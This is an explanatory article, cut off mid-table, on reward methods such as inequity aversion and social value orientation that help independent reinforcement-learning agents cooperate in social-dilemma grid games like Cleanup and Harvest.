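# Reward methods that lead independent learning agents to cooperate: inequity aversion, social value orientation, causal influence and reciprocity compared

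## Social dilemmas and why selfish learners fail in them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. When each agent learns only from its own reward, the group often does badly because the agents use up a resource that could have lasted, or all neglect a chore that everyone's income depends on. These are social dilemmas, in which each individual gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. One approach is to change the reward each agent learns from, while keeping the environment and the learning algorithm the same. Four such changes, dating from 2018 to 2020, are inequity aversion, social value orientation, causal influence and reciprocity. How much each can help depends on why the agents fail without it.

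### Learning alone and learning in company

An agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and repeats. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes, and here that rule is a neural network. Learning adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward over time. The reward the game gives, such as +1 for an apple, is called extrinsic, and any reward a designer adds to it is called intrinsic.

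Later rewards count for less, because a reward r that arrives t steps from now adds only γᵗ·r to the agent's sum, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value, and one 200 steps away counts for 13%.

In the simplest arrangement, every agent is an independent learner, which means it updates its own policy from its own experience and shares no parameters with the others. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment, and as Leibo and colleagues point out, that environment changes as the others learn. For example, an agent may learn to wait in an orchard because another agent is doing the work that makes the apples grow. A few thousand episodes later, the other agent may have learned to wait there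 too, so the apples stop growing and waiting no longer earns a reward.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known social dilemma has two players and one decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, it goes back to an experiment of early 1950 in which a pair of the investigators' colleagues played the game one hundred times in a row; the story about prison sentences is Albert Tucker's. Each player either cooperates or defects. With the payoffs that Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments, the game looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

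| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is better either way (it "dominates"), so two players who each make the best choice for themselves get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone.

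Players here have two temptations to defect: greed, the 2 points gained by exploiting a cooperator (5 against 3), and fear, the 1 point lost by being the only cooperator (0 against 1). In the definition that Leibo and colleagues use, a game with either temptation is a social dilemma if mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (3 against 1), being exploited (3 against 0) and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (3 against 2.5). Chicken has greed without fear, because mutual defection is the worst outcome. Stag Hunt has fear without greed, because defecting against a cooperator gains nothing but cooperating with a defector loses points. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. To make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, a designer therefore has to shift the difference in reward toward cooperation by more than 2 points when the other player cooperates and by more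 than 1 point when the other player defects.

### Many steps and many players

Overfishing is a pattern of behaviour over a season, and it comes in degrees. Leibo and colleagues introduced the term sequential social dilemma for games like this, in which cooperation is a property of a whole policy rather than a single move. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other, and two hits remove the rival from play for a while. Since no single shot makes a player a defector, the researchers classified whole policies. They treated peaceable policies that had emerged when apples were plentiful as cooperators, and aggressive ones that had emerged when apples were scarce as defectors. They then played these policies against each other and put the returns in a two-by-two table, which had the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. A weakness of this approach is that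 the researcher chooses where to draw the line between peaceable and aggressive.

With more than two players a table becomes unwieldy, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replaced it with two curves. Fix one player out of N and let k of the others cooperate. Write C(k) for that player's average return if it cooperates and D(k) if it defects. The game, together with the chosen sets of cooperating and defecting policies, is a sequential social dilemma when three conditions hold:

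- C(N − 1) > D(0): everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting.
- C(N − 1) > C(0): everyone cooperating beats being the lone cooperator.
- D(k) > C(k) when k is small (fear), or when k is large (greed), or both.

(The paper's own subscripts sometimes count all the cooperators and sometimes only the others. Here k always counts the others.)

A plot of C and D against k is called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose five players hold 1 point each and may put it into a pot, which is tripled and shared equally among all five. A contributor ends up with C(k) = 0.6(k + 1), and a free-rider, who keeps the point and still gets a share, ends up with D(k) = 1 + 0.6k. The two lines are parallel, with defection always 0.4 higher. The higher line at any k marks the better choice for the one undecided player, so here defecting is always better, and fear and greed both hold.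 Both lines rise with k because each extra contributor helps everyone else. Each player ends up with 3 points if everyone cooperates (the right-hand end of the cooperation line) but only 1 if everyone defects (the left-hand end of the defection line).

Diagrams from trained agents are less tidy. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) includes one for a game in which a player can "tag" another to remove it for 25 steps. Late in training, taggers earned more than non-taggers however many players tagged, so in equilibrium everybody tags. Yet the average return across all players was highest with seven non-taggers.

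The timing of rewards also matters for learning. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal if, over a short enough horizon, the policy with the highest reward is always a defecting one, whatever the other players do. Selfish behavior brings an immediate gain in these dilemmas, but the damage comes later.

### The test games

Much of the evidence on the four methods comes from a few small grid games.

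**Cleanup** is a public goods dilemma, in which somebody must bear a private cost to provide a thing that all share. In the version of Hughes and colleagues, five agents earn +1 for every apple they eat in an orchard. How fast apples grow depends on a river some distance away. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 on each step until it covers 40% of the water; growth in the orchard falls in a straight line as waste builds up, and at saturation it stops. Every episode starts with the river saturated, so nobody earns anything until somebody leaves the orchard and cleans. Cleaning itself pays nothing. (The paper's supplement prints a growth probability that rises with waste. The main text has the relation the right way round.)

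**Harvest** is a commons dilemma that requires restraint rather than work. Apples again pay +1, but they regrow only near other apples. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an empty spot with three or more apples within two grid steps regrows with probability 0.05 per step, a wait of about 20 steps. The probability is 0.02 with two apples nearby and 0.005 with one, a wait of about 200 steps. With none, it is zero for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Perolat and colleagues introduced the game with faster apple regrowth and the 25-step time-out beam, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

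**HarvestPatch** is a variant from McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. The apples grow in separate patches, and each apple is within regrowth range (a radius of 3) of every other apple in its own patch but of none in other patches. A patch dies permanently when an agent eats its last apple, however many apples remain elsewhere. This makes it easy to identify the selfish act, which is eating an "endangered" apple, the last one left in its patch. The group can harvest indefinitely if all players abstain, but a player who eats an endangered apple gets +1 immediately while the others lose the patch.

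In all of these games except the original Harvest, agents can also fine one another with a beam. A hit subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's, and a miss subtracts nothing. No agent receives the fine, so each hit lowers the group's total reward by the value of 51 apples. A group can therefore keep its orchard healthy and still have a very low total reward.

**Coins** has only two players and no beam. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) uses a 5×5 board and games of about 500 steps. Coins appear in two colours, one for each player. Picking up any coin gives a player +1, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2, which lowers the pair's total by 1. Two players who grab everything will on average take as many wrong coins as right ones, so their joint total is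 near zero.

The scores that Lerer and Peysakhovich report for their trained policies let us reconstruct a payoff table. Two cooperators earned about 68 each, and two grabbers earned about 2 each. When a grabber met a cooperator, the grabber earned about 109 and the cooperator lost about 56. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma with a greed gap of 41 and a fear gap of 58.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, found a different result for the same game. They rebuilt Coins, Cleanup, Harvest and several other games to run fast on graphics processors, and drew Schelling diagrams by mixing agents trained on a common reward with agents trained on individual reward. Their Cleanup shows greed: apples need at least three cleaners, and once enough others are cleaning, an agent gets more reward by staying in the orchard. Their Harvest shows fear, and in its open version a single defector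 is enough to hurt everyone badly. Their Coins also shows fear but not greed, since an agent did better by cooperating with a cooperator, which is odd in a game that gives +1 for any coin. The most likely explanation is that a Schelling diagram measures the particular policies a team has trained, and reflects the rules of the game only through them, so two teams can run nominally the same game and find somewhat different dilemmas.

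### Measuring a group

One agent's reward is a poor indicator of how well the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined a set of group measures, and later studies used most of them.

Collective return is the extrinsic reward of all agents over an episode, which some papers sum and others average. Hughes and colleagues describe it as an average over players, but their formula divides the total by the length of the episode. Because of these differences, readers should compare conditions within a paper before comparing numbers across papers.

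Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of how unevenly a group shares its income:

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is agent i's return. Equal shares give 1. Two agents with returns of 30 and 10 give 0.75. If one agent out of five takes everything, the result is 0.2 and not 0, because the floor is 1/N. The formula also assumes that returns are not negative, and a few fines of 50 can upset that. A high value is no proof of success either: five agents with one apple each score a perfect 1.

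Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) expresses it as a fraction of the episode, so perfectly even harvesting scores 0.5. The paper's selfish agents scored 0.1 in Harvest, which means they collected most of their rewards near the start of each episode.

### How selfish learning goes wrong

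Perolat and colleagues first placed a single agent on a small map of Harvest. It learned to leave enough apples standing and came close to the best possible policy. The learning algorithm can therefore learn to harvest sustainably when one agent bears all the consequences.

A group on a larger map behaved differently. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents acted at random, ate the apples they came across and did rather well. Then every agent became good at finding apples, so together they stripped the map by about the middle of each episode. At the low point, around episode 1,500, they collected less than half of what they had collected while acting at random.

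Returns later recovered because the agents had learned to tag one another, not because they harvested with restraint. Tagging kept part of the population out of play, so fewer agents were harvesting apples. When the researchers disabled tagging, the final policies were much less sustainable. In other experiments, some agents learned to hold a territory and harvest it carefully. On maps with walls and single entrances, this produced lasting inequality, and the first agent to learn the strategy took the largest share.

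Selfish agents also failed to cooperate in other games. Those trained by Guo and colleagues scored zero in Cleanup, and those trained by Lerer and Peysakhovich ended up grabbing coins of every colour.

Hughes and colleagues trace such failures to two difficulties. The first is collective action. Several agents have to arrive at compatible policies together, and an agent that starts cooperating alone mostly benefits the others. In Cleanup, a lone cleaner spends its time at the river while the others eat. The second is temporal credit assignment, the problem of linking an action to a much later consequence. An agent that leaves a lone apple standing in Harvest gives up 1 point for certain. Any new apple beside it will take about 200 steps to grow. With a γ of 0.99, that delay reduces the new apple's reward to 0.13, and another agent may well have eaten both apples by then.

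The difficulties make each other worse. An agent needs many consistent examples to learn a delayed consequence, but the other agents are also learning, which makes the examples inconsistent. A reward that arrives at the moment of the selfish act, rather than after the orchard dies, would help with both.

### Why not pay everyone the group's reward?

The obvious fix for agents that each learn only from their own reward is to give every agent the group's total reward. In principle, this removes the dilemma because no agent can gain at the others' expense, but it makes the learning problem harder.

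Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, named the "lazy agent" problem and illustrated it with football. Two players learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes better at shooting. The team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns not to shoot and never gets the practice it needs to improve. In the researchers' experiments, when a single central learner controlled two agents, one became active and the other idle.

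Independent learners trained on a fully shared team reward face a related problem, spurious reward. An agent that stood still while a teammate scored out of its sight gets the same credit as the scorer, so training reinforces standing still. As the number of agents grows, each agent's own actions account for a smaller share of its reward. The resulting laziness is a failure of learning, not of incentives. An idle agent whose work would raise the team's total would itself earn more by working, but the reward signal is too noisy for it to learn this.

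McKee and colleagues describe a variant in which some agents give up on their own task, optimise for the common reward and keep doing the group's chores whoever their partners are. In Guo and colleagues' Cleanup, a common reward did far better than pure selfishness but worse than partial sharing.

Training agents on the group's total reward also has practical problems. Hughes and colleagues note that privacy may make that total unavailable, and Eccles and colleagues note that a group trained this way is easily exploited by a selfish learner who joins it.

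### Bonuses that are meant to change the answer

Adding a bonus to an agent's reward is an old practice, and for most of its history the worry was that the bonus would change what the agent ends up doing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this for a single agent. Give every state s of the world a number Φ(s), its potential, and on each move from s to s′ pay

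F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode, these bonuses mostly cancel. The first is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted by one step, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and its last term cancels the first term of the bonus before it. Later bonuses cancel in the same way. If the final state has potential zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonuses can therefore help an agent find the best policy sooner, but they don't change which policy is best.

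Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential-based bonuses leave a game's Nash equilibria unchanged even when it has many players with differing interests. This guarantee is a drawback in a social dilemma, because a potential-based bonus in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma would leave mutual defection as the only equilibrium. In a game with several equilibria, the bonus could at most affect which one the learners reach.

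The theorem also has a converse, which is that any bonus without this form may change the equilibria of some game. The four methods depend on this because they are meant to make a different policy the best one, but the mathematics does not guarantee that the new equilibrium is better than the old. An agent trained on such a bonus also no longer maximises its extrinsic reward, so others may be able to exploit it.

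Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues took from behavioural economics, subtracts a penalty when an agent earns less than the others, more than the others, or both. Social value orientation, which McKee and colleagues took from social psychology, sets a target for how reward is split between an agent and the rest of its group and penalises any distance from that target. Causal influence rewards an agent for actions that change other agents' choices, regardless of what anyone earns. Reciprocity, in the version of Eccles and colleagues, rewards an agent for matching how much good or harm another agent does.

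## Inequity aversion: penalties for earning more or less than others

Inequity aversion began as an explanation of human behaviour. People in laboratory games often share money with strangers or pay to punish a free-rider, yet in market experiments they accept deals that leave one side with almost nothing. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, showed that one assumption could explain both patterns: some people dislike earning less than others and, usually less strongly, dislike earning more. These dislikes are usually called envy and guilt, though in a learning agent they are only penalties.

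### The utility function

If n players receive payoffs x₁ to xₙ, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − (αᵢ/(n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − (βᵢ/(n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The α term (envy) adds up how far ahead each richer player is, and the β term (guilt) adds up how far behind each poorer player is. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the comparisons from counting more in larger groups.

Suppose a player has 6 points while two others have 10 and 2, and that α = 1 and β = 0.5. The envy penalty is 1/2 × 4 = 2 points and the guilt penalty is 0.5/2 × 4 = 1 point, so the player's utility is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. The 8-point gap between the other two players doesn't affect the player's utility, because each player only compares their own score with others' scores.

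Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. In a two-player game, a richer player with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over. Fehr and Schmidt thought β = 1 implausible because the player would throw a dollar away to shrink the lead. They put no upper limit on α. With α = 4, a player who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so costs the other player at least $1.25.

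### Guilt and envy in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is still worth 3 and mutual defection 1, because both players earn the same amount in each case. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 points more than the cooperator, so that outcome is now worth 5 − 5β to the defector, where β is the guilt weight. Cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator if 3 > 5 − 5β, which holds when β is above 0.4.

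An agent that cooperates against a defector earns 5 points less than its opponent and has a utility of −5α, while defecting would give it 1. Defecting is therefore better for all values of α and β, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

With α = 1 and β = 0.6 for both players, the game becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | −5, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −5 | 1, 1 |

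The penalties remove greed, because exploiting a cooperator now gives 2 instead of 5, but they raise fear from 1 point to 6. The game is now a Stag Hunt, with one equilibrium in which both players cooperate and another in which both defect, so each player's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives how confident a player has to be. If q is the probability that the other player cooperates, then with these payoffs cooperation is the better choice when

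q(5β − 2) > (1 − q)(1 + 5α).

With β = 0.6 and no envy (α = 0), cooperation requires q to be above 1/2. Raising α to 1 raises that threshold to 6/7, or about 86%. Envy appears only on the right-hand side of the inequality, so more of it always makes cooperation harder to justify.

Both players also need enough guilt. If only one has a guilt weight above 0.4, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt point out that cooperation is easier to reach when the players move in turn. A selfish player who moves first will cooperate if the second player has enough guilt, because the second player will then copy the first player's move.

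### Why envy needs a way to punish

Larger groups have the same problem. In the earlier five-player example, each player can put 1 point into a pot that is tripled and split equally. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 3. If one player holds back, that player gets 3.4 while the other four get 2.4. Guilt then lowers the free-rider's reward by β × 1, so a weight β above 0.4 again makes contributing the better choice.

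But two selfish players out of five are enough to end all contributions. A contributor beside two free-riders earns 1.8 points while they each earn 2.8, and with α = 1 envy lowers the contributor's utility to 1.3. Free-riding too would earn the contributor 2.2 points, or a utility of 1.9 after subtracting 0.3 for guilt if β = 0.6, so the contributor stops. Fehr and Schmidt found that people behave in much the same way. In the last round of the public goods experiments they collected, 73% of 1,042 subjects contributed nothing.

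Things change if players can pay to reduce one another's payoffs. Envy now gives a contributor a reason to spend money on punishing a free-rider, and if potential free-riders expect this, they contribute. Fehr and Schmidt proved that a single enforcer can be enough to hold an otherwise selfish group to full contribution. The enforcer needs enough guilt to contribute when everyone else does, and enough envy for the threat to be credible. If each point of punishment costs the enforcer c points, the envy condition is

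c < α / ((n − 1)(1 + α)).

In Cleanup and Harvest, an agent loses 1 point to fine another agent 50, so c = 0.02. In a group of five, an envy weight of 0.09 is then enough to satisfy the condition. In the pot game, a punishment of about 1.02 points would reduce the free-rider's score from 3.4 to 2.38, which is the same as the enforcer's and below the 3 points the free-rider would have had by contributing.

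Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment in which the same people played with and without punishment. Roughly 80% contributed everything in the final round when they could punish, and most contributed close to nothing when they could not. The theory doesn't guarantee full contribution, since zero contribution is also an equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt expected players to settle on full contribution because it is the only outcome that is both efficient and equal, but learning agents may not reach it as easily.

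### From final payoffs to a stream of rewards

In a grid game, payoffs are final only when the episode ends, which is too late to help an agent learn which of its thousand actions was selfish. Comparing rewards at each step also fails, because it penalizes agents even when they share equally. If two agents take turns eating apples, they earn the same overall, but whenever one eats, it is 1 point ahead and the other is 1 point behind, so both are penalized.

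Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards. Each agent j has a running sum e of its recent extrinsic rewards r, updated at every step t:

eⱼᵗ = γλ·eⱼᵗ⁻¹ + rⱼᵗ

Here γ is the discount factor and λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. Suppose that γλ = 0.95. An apple adds 1 to the smoothed reward at first, 0.95 one step later and about 0.5 after 14 steps. An agent that eats every ten steps has a smoothed reward of 2 on average, and one that eats every five steps has 4. Comparing smoothed rewards therefore shows which agent has earned more recently, rather than which one ate on this step.

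The reward that agent i learns from is then

uᵢᵗ = rᵢᵗ − (α/(N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(eⱼᵗ − eᵢᵗ, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(eᵢᵗ − eⱼᵗ, 0)

where N is the number of agents. (The paper's printed equation has a wrong subscript in the guilt term.) Every agent also observes all the smoothed rewards at each step, in addition to its 15 × 15 view of the map.

The experiments trained five independent learners with the A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) algorithm. Each agent's network outputs a policy and an estimate of future reward. Updates make an action more likely if it leads to more reward than estimated, and less likely if it leads to less. Twenty-four copies of each agent play simultaneously in separate copies of the game, and all contribute updates.

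Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt. Estimates of these weights in people are much closer together. In a meta-analysis, Nunnari and Pozzi estimated the average person's envy at 0.43 and guilt at 0.29, with a lot of variation between people and between tasks.

The two sets of numbers are not really comparable, though, because the penalty applies on every step for as long as the gap lasts. With γλ = 0.95, an agent that moves one apple ahead of all the others loses 0.05 points on the first step and 0.0475 on the next. If no other agent eats, the penalties add up to 1 point, as much as the apple was worth, or somewhat less after discounting. A weight that looks negligible in the one-shot formula can therefore stop an agent from eating.

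The envy weight gives an agent a reason to fine over-eaters that a selfish agent lacks. Suppose an over-eater has a smoothed reward of 10, an envious agent has 4 and the other three have less. The envious agent loses 5/4 × 6 = 7.5 points per step. If it hits the over-eater with the beam, it loses 1 point, but the over-eater's smoothed reward drops by 50, which removes the penalty immediately.

### Three games with a button

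Hughes and colleagues first checked whether the penalties produce recognisable fairness in simple situations modelled on the dictator game. In that game, one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger, who has no say. In one study that Fehr and Schmidt cite, only about 20% of people gave nothing, as a selfish person would. Another 20% gave half, and the rest gave something in between.

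In the grid versions, two agents collect apples in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button:

- In *Dictate apples*, all the apples start in the left room. The left agent can send whatever it hasn't yet eaten to the right room.
- In *Give apples*, the left agent starts with twice as many apples as the right agent. It can add apples to the right room at no cost to its own supply.
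- In *Take apples*, the left agent again starts with twice as many. The right agent can destroy all the apples remaining in the left room, and gains none of them.

As expected, selfish agents didn't press the button in any of the games. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often in *Give apples* and *Dictate apples*, even though in *Dictate apples* this could only reduce their own extrinsic reward. Envious agents pressed it in *Take apples*, where doing so only made the richer agent poorer.

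The results in *Take apples* show a risk of penalizing agents for earning less than others. The penalty shrinks whether the poorer agent gains or the richer one loses, and destroying apples is often the easier way to close the gap.

### Cleaning and fining

In Cleanup, two agents in groups of five guilty agents came to clean the river consistently, and the group's collective return was much higher than that of selfish agents. According to Hughes and colleagues, this happens because an agent that is ahead of the others can reduce its guilt penalty most quickly by cleaning, which makes apples grow for others to eat. Agents learn this link fairly easily by trial and error. However, the effect depends on having many guilty agents in the group.

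Envy brought no such improvement in Cleanup. An envious agent can fine the agents in the orchard, but a fine doesn't make cleaning more rewarding. At most, it pushes the fined agent to try something else, and cleaning is only one of many alternatives.

The pattern was reversed in Harvest. Five guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones in collective return, apples eaten and sustainability. An agent's guilt penalty in this game depends on which apples happen to be near which agents, and this changes quickly, so the penalty is a noisy signal of whether the agent has been harvesting sustainably.

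Envy made a much larger difference, even when only one agent in five was envious. That agent fined those that ate too much, and the others learned to harvest more sustainably. It resembles Fehr and Schmidt's lone enforcer, except that an agent with only the envy penalty has no guilt penalty to restrain its own harvesting.

Hughes and colleagues call the outcome "grossly inefficient". The orchard survived and the agents ate many more apples, but they lost a large part of what they gained to fines.

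### Why the timing matters

These penalties could make an agent more cooperative because they change which behaviour yields the most reward over a whole episode, or because they arrive soon after the act that caused them. Hughes and colleagues tested whether timing matters by delaying the intrinsic reward, which keeps the penalties about the same size but separates them in time from the behaviour that produced them.

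When the penalties were delayed, guilt no longer raised the collective return in Cleanup. In Harvest, envy no longer led to effective policing, and the improvement in apple consumption disappeared. This is good evidence that the penalties need to come at the right time. But a late penalty also falls on whatever the agent is doing when it arrives and may discourage good behaviour, so these results don't show that timing is all the penalties contribute.

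The paper's supplement gives a theoretical account of the same effect, using a Schelling diagram. (This part of the supplement uses α for guilt and β for envy, but the symbols here follow the main text, which does the reverse.) In the short term, before any damage arrives, a defector earns d and a cooperator earns c, with d > c. These payoffs don't depend on how many others cooperate, so the diagram has two flat lines with defection on top. If a fraction f of a large group cooperates, the average income is d − (d − c)f.

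Now add guilt. A defector is ahead of the average by (d − c)f, so its payoff falls to

d − β(d − c)f.

Cooperators have the lowest income, so the guilt penalty doesn't apply to them and their line stays at c. The defection line falls as cooperators become more common, and drops below the cooperation line if the penalty is strong enough. For example, if c = 1, d = 2 and β = 2, a defector gets 2 − 2f, which is less than a cooperator gets once more than half of the group cooperates. Cooperating is then better even in the short term, so agents no longer have to learn about consequences hundreds of steps away.

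The lines cross only if the guilt weight in this calculation is above 1, which Hughes and colleagues don't mention. Their best weight was 0.05, but smoothing increases its effect. An agent with a steady income has a smoothed reward of 1/(1 − γλ) times what it earns per step, so the effective weight is 0.05/(1 − γλ). This is above 1 if γλ is above 0.95, so the argument is at least compatible with the weight they used.

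The diagram also suggests why the effect of guilt depends on the game. Guilt makes cooperation attractive only once many agents are already cooperating. According to Hughes and colleagues, the behaviour that agents first learn in Cleanup includes enough cooperation for guilt to have this effect, but in Harvest they first learn to eat.

An envious cooperator earns (d − c)(1 − f) less than the average, so the envy penalty initially lowers the cooperation line, most of all when cooperators are rare. But the penalty also motivates cooperators to fine others. If the fines fall mainly on defectors, the defection line drops by more than the cooperation line.

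Hughes and colleagues write both losses as multiples of (d − c)(1 − f), with a larger multiple for defectors. If c = 1 and d = 2 again, and the multiples are 1 for cooperators and 3 for defectors, a cooperator gets f and a defector gets 3f − 1. Cooperating is therefore better while less than half of the group cooperates. This means envy can start cooperation when nearly everyone defects, as at the start of training in Harvest.

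This part of the argument is weaker because it assumes that defectors receive most of the fines. Hughes and colleagues offer two reasons why they might: staying away from the agent that fines may mean eating less, and agents that fine have reason not to provoke others that can fine them in return. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the formula, which makes an envious agent target anyone who is ahead, including an agent that did well by harvesting carefully.

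### Guilty agents and selfish partners

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are quite exploitable. Suppose four players in the pot game have a guilt weight of 0.6 and no envy, and the fifth is selfish. A guilty player who stopped contributing would gain 0.4 points, but it would also move 1 point ahead of each of the three remaining contributors and incur a guilt penalty of 0.6/4 × 3 = 0.45. The guilty players therefore keep contributing, and each ends up with 2.4 points while the selfish player gets 3.4.

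With two selfish players, the guilt from stopping falls to 0.3, less than the 0.4 gained by stopping, so cooperation collapses. Guilt thus lets a few free-riders exploit a group, and it fails to sustain cooperation when there are more of them. It never leads an agent to withhold help from the free-rider in particular. Envy leads agents to respond to free-riders by fining them, but the fines lower the group's total reward.

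### Judging by results

Hughes and colleagues also list as a limitation that the agents respond to outcomes rather than predictions. In a game with a lot of chance, income is noisy evidence of how an agent has behaved or intends to behave. An agent that restrained itself can have the same smoothed reward as one that searched greedily and found nothing. Fehr and Schmidt had deliberately made a similar choice. They agreed that people care about intentions, but they wanted a model for markets and larger groups, and the existing theory of intentions covered only two-player games.

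Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, tried looking forward instead. Their agents learn from a combination of everyone's discounted future returns R:

u = (Σⱼ wⱼRⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weights w set how much each agent's return counts, and ρ sets how much equality counts. If two agents have returns of 9 and 1 and equal weights, ρ = 1 gives their average, 5, while ρ = −1 gives 1.8, much closer to the poorer agent's return. In Cleanup and Harvest, these agents had higher collective returns than inequity-averse agents and shared them more equally. The method changed both the time horizon and the form of the preference, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from looking forward.

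More direct evidence comes from *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), which reran the inequity-averse agent of Hughes and colleagues with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a newer learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. In Cleanup with five agents, inequity-averse agents together collected 964 points per episode, compared with 248 for selfish agents, and the poorest agent's return rose from 5 to 96. The original finding therefore also holds with a different learning algorithm.

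But the guilt penalty had to be weak, because a strong one made the agents stop eating altogether. Mohamed and colleagues think the smoothed reward causes this. It counts an apple as soon as an agent eats it but gives a cleaner no credit for the apples its work will soon produce, so the eater's lead looks larger than it is.

They tested a remedy in a variant whose agents estimate one another's rewards instead of observing them. When each comparison also included expected future income, the collective return in Cleanup roughly doubled, to 1,353, and all five agents shared the apples and the cleaning about equally. The remedy depended on agents seeing the whole map. With the 15 × 15 view that Hughes and colleagues used, the estimates of future income produced false income gaps and cooperation broke down.

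### Choosing the weights and the mix

A designer also has to decide how many agents should be envious or guilty, which Hughes and colleagues count as another setting to tune. The right mix differs between their two games, since nearly all agents should be guilty in Cleanup but one envious agent is enough in Harvest.

Results from Mohamed and colleagues suggest that a poorly chosen penalty can be worse than none. In their version of Harvest, seven inequity-averse agents averaged a collective return of −1,935, against 211 for selfish agents. Only fines can produce a negative total, so at least some of the groups must have spent much of their time fining each other. This probably happened because all seven agents had a reason to fine and could keep fining each other indefinitely, whereas a single such agent may keep order. The average is very uncertain (the 95% interval is ±4,576 across eight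 runs), and the experiment used more agents than the original and a different learning algorithm.

Larger groups did worse in Cleanup too, even though the researchers tuned the weights separately for each group size. Three agents collected 820 points in total, or 273 each, while five collected 193 each and seven collected 49 each. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that each agent in a larger group has more agents it can fall behind, but they haven't isolated the cause.

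All of these games offer every agent the same rewards for the same actions. Fehr and Schmidt predicted that cooperation would be harder to sustain when a public good is worth more to some players than to others, because efficiency and equality then conflict. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) examines this problem in learning agents.

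## Social value orientation: a target split between self and others

Inequity aversion penalizes agents least when everyone earns the same. Social value orientation (SVO) allows other divisions of reward, with a single angle setting how much an agent's own reward counts relative to everyone else's. Psychologists used the idea to explain why people in experiments often pass up the choice that would pay them most.

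### Given and effective matrices

In 1978 the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut proposed an explanation as part of their interdependence theory. The payoffs a situation offers form a "given" matrix. People rework it according to how they value one another's outcomes, and the resulting "effective" matrix predicts their behaviour better than the given one. *Self-Interest and Beyond* (Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a couple who want to go to the cinema together but like different films. Their tastes make up the given matrix. Once each also counts the other's enjoyment, the payoffs change and one of them may be happy to give way.

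Van Lange and colleagues list several things a person might value besides their own payoff: the joint payoff, a small gap between the two payoffs, the other person's payoff, their lead over the other person, or the other person's loss. The table shows how most of these change a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| What the player values | Both cooperate | Player cooperates, other defects | Player defects, other cooperates | Both defect | Best choice |
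|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Defect |
| Joint payoff | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | Cooperate |
| Other's payoff | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Own lead | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 | Defect |
| A small gap | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 | Copy the other |

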